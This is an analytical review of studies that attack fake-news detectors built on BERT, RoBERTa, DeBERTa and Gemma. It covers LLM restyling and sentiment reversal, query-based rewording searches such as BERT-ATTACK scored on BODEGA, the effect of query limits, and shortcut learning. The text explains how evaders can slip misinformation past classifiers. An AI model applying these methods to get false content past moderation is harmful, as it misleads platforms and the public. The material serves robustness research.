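Many verdicts can also change with only a small drop in F1, as shown in *MANTIS* (2026), the newest test of the same encoders on these two datasets. It used GPT-5-mini to change one aspect of each article at a time, with strict instructions to keep the claims, numbers and degree of certainty. Fake articles became more like mainstream news in writing style, more neutral in emotion, or more like public information in how they addressed the reader. Real articles became more like a tabloid, more emotional, or more focused on engaging the reader. Two people checked 60 pairs of originals and rewrites, half of them in English, and agreed that 58 had kept their factual claims.

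The scores are macro-F1, averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset and detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, BERT | 86.6 | 81.4 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| PolitiFact, RoBERTa | 89.8 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| PolitiFact, DeBERTa | 88.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| GossipCop, BERT | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| GossipCop, RoBERTa | 74.3 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| GossipCop, DeBERTa | 66.0 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 63.7 |

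On GossipCop, RoBERTa lost about 1 point to the change of style and gained a little from the change of framing. Yet 15.65 per cent of the articles it had classified correctly were misclassified after at least one of the three rewrites. That is about 184 of the 1,584 test articles. Across the three rewrites, the net loss was only about 22 correct verdicts, so at least 160 other verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. These gains keep average accuracy steady, but they don't help a platform that wants consistent verdicts or hinder an evader, who needs only one version of an article to pass.

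On PolitiFact, restyling lowered the three encoders' scores by 4 to 8 points in *MANTIS*, compared with 11 to 13 in the older test. The newer instructions name no outlet and forbid exaggeration, so GPT-5-mini may have changed the style or the claims less than GPT-3.5 did. Either would make the loss smaller, and with 90 test articles, some of the difference could be chance. Changing the framing lowered RoBERTa's score by 9 points, slightly more than changing the style did, so a detector can be vulnerable to features of presentation that have little to do with tabloids. *MANTIS* does not include LUN, where the losses were largest, so the evidence for those losses comes only from GPT-3.5's rewrites.

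### Changing the sentiment

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth introduced a detector called AdSent and changed only the sentiment of each article. Because earlier studies had found that fake news tends to be more negative and real news more positive, they had an LLM rewrite real articles to sound negative and fake ones to sound positive, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. As in the SheepDog sets, the two classes moved in opposite directions.

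RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 81.33 to 59.82 on PolitiFact and from 74.05 to 57.96 on GossipCop. The GossipCop result is more surprising, because RoBERTa lost 16 points when sentiment was reversed but had lost 3, from the same clean score, when publisher style was reversed. The features it relies on there may survive a change of outlet and still be easy to disturb. The PolitiFact result needs more caution, because RoBERTa's clean score is 6 points below the one Wu and colleagues reported for the same split.

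To find out which sentiment does the most harm, Tahmasebi and colleagues made positive, negative and neutral versions of every article and counted the verdicts that changed from right to wrong. They did this only for a prompted model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The counts for GossipCop are:

| New sentiment | Fake articles newly accepted, out of 267 | Real articles newly rejected, out of 633 |
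|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 260 |
| Negative | 34 | 299 |
| Neutral | 128 | 81 |

Rewriting fake articles in a neutral tone made the model miss almost half of those it had caught before. Rewriting real articles in a strongly positive or negative tone made the model label them as fake. The positive and negative versions had similar effects, which contradicts the idea that a cheerful tone in particular makes a fake article pass as real.

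When Tahmasebi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned encoder, DeBERTa, on GossipCop articles that were all neutral, it identified 86.86 per cent of the fake ones but only 55.30 per cent of the real ones, so it mistook real articles for fake more often than the reverse. They nevertheless conclude that current models in general tend to take neutral articles for real. DeBERTa's PolitiFact figures can't be used to check this because they are inconsistent. Its precision for real articles is perfect, which means that no fake article passed as real, yet its recall for fake articles is 40 per cent. On the neutral GossipCop articles, DeBERTa's macro-F1 was 70.35, only about 3 points below the clean score in the paper by Wu and colleagues. Removing the emotion from every article thus seems to reduce a trained encoder's performance much less than reversing it between the classes.

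The rewriting sometimes changed the facts. A misinformation expert compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten for each sentiment. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the LLM had altered quotations. In the main test, the real articles were the ones rewritten negatively. If three in ten of them had become false, and RoBERTa had recognised this as well as it recognises other false articles, about 9 of the 21.5 points lost on PolitiFact would be correct answers counted as errors. Three in ten is a very rough estimate, and an altered quotation need not make a whole article false, but the headline figures probably overstate the attack's strength somewhat.

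*MANTIS* gives a further reason for doubt. When its rewriter changed only the emotion, RoBERTa's score did not fall on PolitiFact and fell by 1 point on GossipCop. *MANTIS* made fake articles neutral and strengthened whatever emotion suited the event in real ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues instead made fake articles positive. RoBERTa may have learned to associate bad news with fake news, in which case switching the sentiment from negative to positive would affect its predictions, but changing only its strength would not. Or the rewrites by Tahmasebi and colleagues may have changed more than the sentiment. To find out which explanation is right, a study would need to make both kinds of change with one rewriter and check the claims in each.

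## Rewording chosen by querying the detector

The fixed tests described so far measure how often a typical rewrite fools the detector. A search instead submits rewrites of each text one after another until the verdict changes. It measures how many texts have at least one rewrite, among those tried, that fools the detector, so the result is close to a worst case for each text.

The two can differ greatly even when each candidate is weak. Suppose every candidate has a probability p of changing the verdict, and the candidates are independent. The probability that at least one of n candidates works is

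1 − (1 − p)^n

If each rewrite independently has a 2 per cent chance of changing the detector's verdict, trying one rewrite per text would change 2 per cent of verdicts, and trying 50 would change 64 per cent. In practice, rewrites of the same text are not independent. All 50 may fail if the detector relies on something that none of them alters, such as a name. But a search can also use the detector's output for each rewrite to choose a better one next time.

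### Scores, verdicts and query limits

BODEGA's testers receive the detector's probability along with its verdict. This helps them a great deal, because a fall in P(fake) from 0.95 to 0.70 shows that a change had some effect, even though the verdict is still "fake". A platform's users would normally learn only that a post had been rejected. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) deliberately built a tester that needs the probability, so that platforms could use it on their own detectors but outsiders could not use it directly.

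The number of queries also matters. The same paper estimates that social media sites let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day, whereas an unlimited search can make thousands of queries about one text. A limit doesn't fully protect a detector, because an attacker who knew the training data could build a similar one and query that instead. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities In Black-box NLP Pipelines* (2026) uses a much stricter set-up, giving the tester only the verdict and 10 queries.

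### BODEGA's four tasks and its score

BODEGA has about 400 test texts for each of four tasks:

- **Hyperpartisan news:** whole articles, labelled by the political bias of the website that published them.
- **Propaganda:** single sentences from news articles, labelled by whether they contain a technique such as flag-waving.
- **Fact-checking:** a claim with sentences from Wikipedia that support or refute it.
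- **Rumours:** Twitter threads, labelled by whether the first post came from a reliable source.

Only the fact-checking labels depend on whether a claim is true. A hyperpartisan site can publish accurate articles, and some rumours turn out to be correct.

The score for each reworded text is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

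Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. The score for a test is the average over all its texts, with failed attempts counted as zero.

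The program replaced "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda sentence, which has 131 characters. The change takes six edits, so character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.954. With an assumed BLEURT value of 0.75, the score is 1 × 0.75 × 0.954 = 0.72.

Now suppose a paraphrase of the whole sentence also changes the verdict and keeps the meaning just as well, but has a character similarity of 0.48. Its score is 1 × 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.36, half as much. Even with perfect semantic similarity, it could score no more than 0.48. The character term therefore penalises a faithful paraphrase for using different words, and it would also penalise an article rewritten in another newspaper's style.

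In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attack programs, including SCPN, a 2018 paraphraser that rewrites whole texts without using the detector's answers. SCPN changed 82 per cent of verdicts on news articles but had a BODEGA score of 0.00, because semantic similarity was 0.09 and character similarity 0.02. Two unrelated English texts of equal length would have more characters in common than that, so SCPN probably returned only a short fragment of each article. The score therefore shows that SCPN paraphrased long texts poorly, not that detectors can withstand good paraphrases.

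### Results by task and text length

The table gives results for BERT-ATTACK, a program that swaps individual words and had the best BODEGA score on most tasks. The figures are averages over four detectors, with no limit on queries. "Any change" is the percentage of all test texts whose verdict changed, including from wrong to right. "Evasion" is the percentage of correctly flagged texts that the program got past the detector. The word counts come from the later paper by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion.

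| Task | Average words | Any change | Evasion | BODEGA score, any change | Queries per text, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 84% | 0.46 | 76 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 83% | 76% | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% | 89% | 0.25 | 860 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% | 85% | 0.56 | 910 |

Attacks on longer texts needed many more queries, but longer texts were no safer when the number of queries was unlimited. BERT-ATTACK changed 90 per cent of verdicts on news articles while keeping character similarity at 0.97. A long article has many places where an attack can try a change, and most of the text can stay the same.

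Przybyła and colleagues describe rumour detection as the hardest task to attack. Attacks changed the verdict least often there, at 62 per cent, but evasion was more common than on any other task. This could happen if "rumour" verdicts were easy to overturn and "not a rumour" verdicts were hard to overturn. Someone spreading rumours needs to overturn only "rumour" verdicts, so the detectors gave little protection. The low BODEGA score of 0.25 is also partly due to a semantic similarity of 0.42, which they advise treating with caution because BLEURT, the measure used, has trouble with Twitter threads.

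Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give adversarial accuracy. BERT classified about three-quarters of the news articles correctly, and BERT-ATTACK changed 96 per cent of its predictions. If correct and incorrect predictions changed equally often, BERT's accuracy would be about 27 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent that subtraction gives, because most of its mistakes would have become correct answers.

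### What a limit of 50 queries changes

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion repeated the test with at most 50 queries per text. They compared BERT-ATTACK with two versions of a program that uses an LLM's rewrites. The table shows the percentage of a fine-tuned BERT detector's verdicts that changed. Its results for the LLM-based program are from the more aggressive version. The figures without a query limit come from the original BODEGA study.

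| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | LLM rewrites, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70 | 35 | 56 |
| Fact-checking | 77 | 31 | 64 |
| Rumours | 44 | 5 | 17 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96 | 0 | 30 |

The 50-query limit halved BERT-ATTACK's success rate on single sentences and reduced it to zero on news articles. BERT-ATTACK used up all 50 queries on every article, so the zero reflects the program's limitations more than the detector's robustness. A version adapted to the limit changed 11 per cent of verdicts, and the LLM-based program changed 30 per cent. The LLM's changes to news articles were also small, with a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.98. On propaganda sentences, semantic similarity was only 0.54, so some of the successful rewrites may have changed the meaning.

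A query limit is therefore useful, particularly for long texts, but a platform can't determine how useful by testing only one attack program. These tests still gave the attacker the detector's probability, and the same programs would probably succeed less often if they received only a verdict.

### A RoBERTa detector trained on attacked texts

The four original BODEGA detectors do not include RoBERTa, but a 2024 competition added it. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, in which six teams attacked a BiLSTM (an older neural network with no pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. The detectors performed the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth, deciding whether a tweet supports a known false claim about COVID-19.

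One of the teams, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, ran the standard BERT-ATTACK on all three detectors. The percentages of verdicts that changed, with no query limit, were:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tweets | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Fact-checking | 86 | 78 | 79 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 97 | 96 | 67 |
| Propaganda | 80 | 69 | 39 |
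| Rumours | 79 | 43 | 41 |

RoBERTa did best on average, at 59 per cent, compared with 72 for BERT and 85 for the BiLSTM. Almost all of its advantage over BERT came from propaganda and hyperpartisan news. On news articles the program also needed 1,744 queries per text against RoBERTa and 615 against BERT.

The organisers trained RoBERTa differently from the other two. They fine-tuned it on the training set, used BERT-ATTACK to reword the training texts (only 6,000 articles for hyperpartisan news, to save computing time), and then fine-tuned it again on the original texts and the rewordings that had worked. The table therefore shows how RoBERTa held up against the program that had produced its extra training examples. Without a RoBERTa fine-tuned only on the original texts for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from the model and how much from the extra training. Lewoniewski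 and colleagues modified BERT-ATTACK, which increased the share of RoBERTa's verdicts it changed by 5 to 8 percentage points on every task.

### How many successes kept the meaning

Some of the changed verdicts were correct. In one fact-checking example, BERT-ATTACK changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American 1986 film. This made the claim false, so a detector that changed its answer from "supported" to "refuted" was right, but the test counted this as a successful attack.

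To see how common this was, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 rewordings with the highest automatic scores for each BODEGA task, all from BERT-ATTACK's run against the BiLSTM. They judged that 66 of the 80 still deserved their original label. Of the 14 failures, eight were among the rumours, five in fact-checking, one in hyperpartisan news and none in propaganda. The failure rate among all successful attacks is probably higher, because this sample included only the highest-scoring ones.

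The competition's organisers checked a random sample of successful attacks, all against RoBERTa on the fact-checking task. *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 rewordings (47 per cent) that kept the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa). If the same share applied to the standard BERT-ATTACK, its success rate of 79 per cent against RoBERTa on fact-checking would fall to about 37 per cent. This estimate is rough because the sample came from six teams' programs, but it suggests that the raw success rates for fact-checking are far too high.

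Altered claims may also help explain why RoBERTa did no better than BERT on this task despite its extra training. If rewording changed the meaning of many training claims but their labels stayed the same, RoBERTa was trained partly on wrong labels.

LLM rewrites seem to preserve meaning somewhat better. Two linguists did a blind comparison of 350 rewrites from the 50-query study with rewrites of the same texts by the strongest competing program. When they had a preference, they chose the LLM-based version as closer in meaning in 64 per cent of propaganda cases, 66 per cent in fact-checking, 69 per cent for rumours and 75 per cent for news articles. They agreed 75 per cent of the time. The result was closer when they judged how natural the language was, and for fact-checking they preferred the LLM-based version only 40 per cent of the time, partly because its text tended to be repetitive.

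One of the texts stated that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse mythology, has eight legs. The LLM-based program changed "legs" to "hooves!", which is odd wording but keeps the number, while BERT-ATTACK changed the number to six. The linguists' preferences show only which of two rewrites was closer to the original, and the closer one may still have changed the label.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

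Przybyła and colleagues conclude that detectors built on newer, larger language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, and suggest that a smaller model may be better where people try to evade detection. For each detector, they compare the highest BODEGA score that any of the eight programs reached when trying to get correctly flagged texts past it, with a higher score meaning a more vulnerable detector. Gemma is a family of language models that Google released in 2024, and the versions here have about 2 and 7 billion parameters.

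| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

They report in their abstract that attacks on Gemma were up to 27 per cent more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes from fact-checking, where attacks scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT, the largest relative difference in BERT's favour. On hyperpartisan news the difference is larger, but there the attacks on BERT were more successful. Averaged over the four tasks, attacks scored 0.45 against Gemma 7B and 0.47 against BERT. The BiLSTM, the smallest and oldest design, was the most vulnerable on every task, so the table doesn't support a general preference for small models.

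The pattern is weaker still when the other attack programs are included. In 32 comparisons, covering eight programs on four tasks, Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT in 14, less vulnerable in 16 and level in two. When any change of verdict counts as a success, it was more vulnerable in only eight and less vulnerable in 22. Gemma 7B withstood the program that changes single characters better than BERT did on all four tasks. On fact-checking, that program got 27 per cent of correctly flagged claims past BERT and 3 per cent past Gemma 7B, and on propaganda the figures were 64 and 29 per cent. The highest scores matter because an attacker would choose the best program available, but most of them come from one program, BERT-ATTACK.

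The models differed in more than size. Przybyła and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights, but for Gemma they trained a small set of added weights and stored the model at reduced numerical precision. Either choice could affect robustness.

The 50-query results are mixed as well. The aggressive LLM-based program changed more of Gemma 7B's verdicts than BERT's on propaganda (75 per cent against 56) and rumours (22 against 17), but fewer on fact-checking (55 against 64) and hyperpartisan news (23 against 30). This reverses the earlier order on fact-checking, the source of the 27 per cent figure. The BiLSTM was again the easiest to fool on all four tasks. In *Know Thine Enemy*, however, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion report that a program that learns from its earlier successes and failures was especially effective against modern LLMs.

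The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one, namely that a larger pretrained model is not reliably more robust than BERT. It comes from fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, so it is not direct evidence about the much larger LLMs that people now prompt for a verdict without training them on the task.

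## How a detector learns style instead of content

The usual explanation for the losses described so far is shortcut learning, in which a detector relies on features that predict the label but have no bearing on truth, such as a publisher's house style. The detector scores well until someone changes those features. There is very strong evidence that trained detectors can learn shortcuts, but it is less certain how much of the loss on restyled news articles comes from them, because other explanations could also account for some of the results.

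### Why held-back articles don't expose a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear elsewhere, it did no better than chance, so it had learned their positions and not the shapes themselves.

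The network could have passed the first test by using any of at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. The held-back pictures fit all three rules equally well, so we can't tell from any score on those pictures which rule the network uses.

Learning a shortcut is different from overfitting, in which a model learns details that apply only to its training examples. An overfitted model does badly on held-out examples, so the usual test reveals the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test because a random split puts the same regularities in both parts of the dataset.

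Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A detector that recognises The Onion and labels the article fake does much the same. More data from the same sources wouldn't help, because the new articles would have the same link between source and label.

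### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that half of the articles are fake and that a detector can read two cues from each article. The style cue matches the true label 90 per cent of the time, and the content cue 75 per cent. The cues are independent within each class, so an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other.

The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of

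ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives log-odds of 2.20 for style and 1.10 for content. Each cue adds its log-odds to the score of the label it supports, and the detector chooses the label with the higher total. With enough data, minimising the training loss leads to the same weights.

| Style cue | Content cue | Share of articles | Total for the correct label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67.5% | 3.30 | Correct |
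| Right | Wrong | 22.5% | 1.10 | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 7.5% | −1.10 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.5% | −3.30 | Wrong |

The detector's verdict always follows style. Content only adjusts its confidence, which is 96 per cent when the two cues agree and 75 per cent when they conflict. It classifies 90 per cent of unaltered articles correctly, the best any detector could do with these two cues. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent if someone rewrites the articles so that style is random, and to 10 per cent if someone reverses the styles so that style agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time.

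The detector's confidence also becomes misleading. On unaltered articles, its average confidence is 90 per cent, the same as its accuracy. On the reversed articles, its average confidence is still 81 per cent, although it is right only 10 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that style agrees with the label in only 70 per cent of the training articles. Its log-odds are then 0.85, less than the 1.10 for content, so the verdict always follows content. Accuracy is 75 per cent whether the style is unaltered, random or reversed. This detector has a lower clean score than the first one but no robustness gap. The difference comes from the training data, since both detectors can read content equally well.

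Real articles contain more than two cues, so the outcome is usually less extreme. The last row of the table adds two more content cues, each correct 75 per cent of the time and independent of the others.

| Cues in the training articles | Unaltered | Style random | Style reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style 90%, one content cue | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Style 70%, one content cue | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Style 90%, three content cues | 93% | 70% | 48% |

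With three content cues, the detector goes against the style cue only when all three point the other way. If it ignored style and took a majority vote of the content cues, it would be right 84 per cent of the time in every column. Compared with that vote, using style raises accuracy by about 8 points on unaltered articles and lowers it by 37 points when someone reverses the style. Ordinary training includes no articles with reversed style, so the loss does not affect what the detector learns.

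### How weak the content cue can be

Wan and colleagues built two datasets that give some idea of how well a detector can judge truth without help from style. They combined questions with their known answers to make true statements, such as that people were last on the moon in December 1972. For the false statements, they had Llama 3 supply a wrong but plausible answer, so true and false statements have nearly the same form.

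The DeBERTa detector scored as high as 99 per cent on ordinary datasets, but only 66.0 per cent on NQ-Misinfo and 61.5 per cent on Streaming-Misinfo, the two new datasets. BERT scored 58.5 and 54.5 per cent on these, respectively. With about 200 test statements in each dataset, a score of 54.5 per cent is hard to tell from guessing.

In the worked example's terms, DeBERTa's two scores correspond to log-odds of 0.66 and 0.47, so a style cue that agreed with the label more than 66 per cent of the time would outweigh either. This comparison may understate how much content can contribute to a verdict on news, because an article usually contains more evidence than a single statement. But it helps explain why a detector would rely heavily on style.

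### Reversing the link on purpose

Wan and colleagues also tested directly for shortcut learning in misinformation detection. They took up to 1,000 texts from each of 16 datasets, the two above and 14 existing ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rewrote every text twice, once with simple words and once with complex words.

In one version of the experiment, Wan and colleagues trained the detector only on fake texts with complex words and real texts with simple words, then tested it on the opposite pairing. They repeated the experiment with the pairings swapped and averaged the results. They did the same with other features, including formal and informal tone, positive and negative sentiment, and the age or gender of an imagined author. They also used three general rewriting instructions, which were to paraphrase the text, make it more convincing, or turn it into a news story.

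The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets, in per cent.

| Texts | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Word choice reversed | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Tone reversed | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Sentiment reversed | 9.1 | 19.2 |
| Rewriting instruction changed | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| Author's age reversed | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Author's gender reversed | 74.3 | 74.0 |

A detector that had learned nothing useful would score about 50 per cent. DeBERTa scored 6.4 per cent, so it had learned a very reliable cue that now led it to the wrong answer. Its highest score on any single dataset with word choice reversed was 21.3 per cent.

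The results for age and gender show that the damage depends on a visible difference between the two versions. When three experts compared pairs of rewrites, they could nearly always tell which one used more complex words, with Cohen's kappa between 0.96 and 1. For the imagined author's age and gender, kappa was close to zero, because Llama 3 wrote almost the same text for a young author as for an old one. This left the detectors little to learn from, and they lost only 4 to 6 points.

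Several smaller experiments support the same explanation:

- On AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, DeBERTa's test accuracy fell as training continued. More training strengthened the wrong rule.
- When Wan and colleagues gradually replaced the AntiVax training texts with ones that had the same pairing as the test, accuracy rose towards 100 per cent, although the test texts never changed. The same feature can therefore ruin a score or inflate it.
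- After training on texts in which sentiment predicted the label, DeBERTa became better at telling positive from negative sentences in two unrelated datasets, by up to 26.7 per cent. It had never seen a sentiment label.
- The detectors' calibration became much worse. Their confidence rose even as their accuracy fell.

DeBERTa did not always rely entirely on the injected feature. Two of the existing datasets, which the paper calls Kaggle1 and Kaggle2, already had features that let it classify 99 per cent of the originals correctly. With sentiment reversed, it still scored 58.0 per cent on Kaggle1 and 74.2 per cent on Kaggle2, compared with 2.8 per cent on Streaming-Misinfo. This fits the worked example, in which style has less influence when the other cues are strong. Those cues need not concern truth, though, and a score of 99 per cent suggests that they may be shortcuts too.

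### What the rewriting costs without the link

The most informative comparison uses rewritten texts in which word choice does not predict the label. Wan and colleagues trained and tested the same detectors on such texts in their ordinary set-up. Their published scores, averaged over the 16 datasets, are as follows.

| Training and test texts | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.1 | 80.2 |
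| Rewritten, word choice unrelated to the label | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| Rewritten, link with word choice reversed at test time | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Rewriting alone lowered scores by about 4 points. Reversing the link lowered them by another 67 points for BERT and 69 for DeBERTa. The rewriter and instructions were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the drop comes from the link the detectors learned in training.

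The FakeNews dataset was the one large exception to the 4-point average. DeBERTa's score on it fell from 99.0 to 80.2 per cent and BERT's from 78.1 to 58.9, even though no link had been reversed. Llama 3 may have removed wording that distinguished the fake articles from the real ones, or it may have damaged the content, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

### How far the result applies

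For these detectors, Wan and colleagues froze the weights of BERT and DeBERTa and trained only a small network on top of them. The result shows that the pretrained features contain enough information about style for a classifier to use. It doesn't show how strongly a detector relies on style when training changes the whole encoder, as in most of the experiments described earlier.

Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent a detector from learning shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned all of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The detector labelled 99.7 per cent of a second, balanced collection as fake, most likely because it had learned to treat longer articles as fake, and both real and fake articles in that collection averaged at least 160 words.

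The reversal is also artificial. In the training texts, the injected feature agreed with the label every time, so its log-odds were in effect infinite and training put almost no pressure on the detectors to use anything else. Ordinary datasets are unlikely to contain such a perfect cue, and an evader could not restyle the real articles. The experiment therefore shows what detectors will learn when a shortcut is available, but the 74-point fall is not an estimate of what an evader could achieve.

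Other limits matter less. The datasets are small, with about 200 test texts at most, and the detectors' scores are the best of five runs. Neither could turn a harmless change into a fall of more than 70 points, and choosing the best run should make the fall look smaller, if anything. (The two LLMs that Wan and colleagues prompted without training had no opportunity to learn the link, and their scores changed far less.)

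### Shortcuts already in the datasets

Wan and colleagues tried to find out whether ordinary datasets contain shortcuts of this kind, without rewriting any texts. They used existing classifiers to identify each text's sentiment, style (subjective or neutral) and topic, and measured its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. They then split the texts so that each trait went with one label in training and with the other in testing. For comparison, they trained the same detector on an equal number of randomly chosen texts and tested it on the same test set.

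The table averages DeBERTa's published scores. The sentiment row covers 15 datasets, because the change for one, RumourEval, is undefined.

| Trait | Random training texts | Reversed link | Datasets where accuracy fell | Rose | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81.3 | 57.4 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Style | 82.2 | 72.9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic | 82.0 | 72.9 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 80.8 | 54.2 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

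Accuracy fell in 47 of the 63 comparisons and rose in seven. The effect of style comes almost entirely from the two question-and-answer datasets. On the 14 existing datasets, DeBERTa's average fell only from 83.7 to 82.4 per cent. When the link with style was reversed, BERT's accuracy rose in seven of them and fell in the other seven. A contrast between subjective and neutral writing therefore doesn't seem to be a strong shortcut in most of these datasets, although other aspects of style could be.

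Many of the individual scores are close to meaningless because the test sets are small, with between 2 and 92 texts each. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent on COCO, a set of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but the style test there has only two texts. DeBERTa's larger gains include eight more correct answers out of 27 on a multilingual dataset, and ten more out of 45 on Streaming-Misinfo when topic was the trait.

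Wan and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose where a trait happened to correlate with the truth. This is hard to reconcile with their design. If each trait switches labels between training and testing, a detector that relies on the trait should lose accuracy, whichever label the trait went with in training. Chance better explains at least the smallest gains.

Judging by the published counts, the test sets may contain only fake texts, which would be a more serious problem. As the paper describes it, the sentiment test for AntiVax should draw on 239 negative fake texts and 223 positive real ones. A fifth of these would be about 92 texts, but the test has 51, which is close to a fifth of the negative fakes alone. For most of the other datasets, the size of the sentiment test is also close to a fifth of the negative fakes, and the test sizes for style and topic likewise follow the number of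 fake texts with one trait.

If that is right, these scores measure how many fakes of one kind the detector caught, and a detector that always answered "fake" would score 100 per cent. This would explain how BERT, trained on random texts, got all 16 of the FakeNews sentiment texts wrong. Unbalanced training data could then also have caused some of the falls. In NQ-Misinfo, 456 real texts are neutral and only 42 fake ones are subjective, so a training set made from these two groups would be about nine-tenths real. DeBERTa could have missed all 92 test texts because it had learned that "real" was nearly always the right answer.

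The experiments with injected features avoid this problem because every text exists in both versions and the test sets keep their original mix of real and fake. Their evidence that detectors learn shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence from natural traits about which shortcuts a particular dataset contains.

### Other explanations for the same losses

Three other explanations could account for at least part of the drop in a detector's performance when someone rewords an article. Each leads to a different prediction than the shortcut explanation does.

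| Explanation | Why the detector makes errors | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Rewording changes a feature that predicted the label | The loss depends on the direction of the change, and reversal can push accuracy far below 50% |
| Unfamiliar text | The detector has never seen writing like this | Any unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy towards 50%, and training on similar wording removes the loss |
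| Altered meaning | The rewrite changes the claim, so the old label is wrong | Checks of the claims find the changes, and even a perfect detector appears to lose accuracy |
| Distorted features | Fine-tuning damages features that the encoder had learned in pretraining | A frozen encoder loses less than a fine-tuned one |

The idea of distorted features comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning with training only the final layer of a frozen encoder. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on test images like those in training, averaging 85 per cent compared with 83 per cent. It was less accurate on images from a different source or in a different style, at 59 per cent compared with 66 per cent.

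A small invented example shows why. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained encoder computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Both weights equal 1, so the feature already equals the correct output. A final layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

If the encoder stays frozen, training raises v to 1 and the model is right for every input. In full fine-tuning, v and b₁ change together, and training stops when their product reaches 1. With very small steps, this happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Training leaves b₂ at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The model is now right on all the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 0.79 instead of 1. Fine-tuning changed the encoder's features only for the kind of input in the training data, and the final layer fits only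 those changed features.

Something similar could happen to RoBERTa when it is trained on one style of news and then used on another. But Kumar and colleagues found the effect when the pretrained features were good and the change in the data was large, and they tested only images. The same 7-point difference may not apply to reworded articles.

None of the three alternatives can be the main cause of the results in the word-choice experiment. The detectors saw both simple and complex wording in training, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the results, and the encoders were frozen, so training could not have distorted their features.

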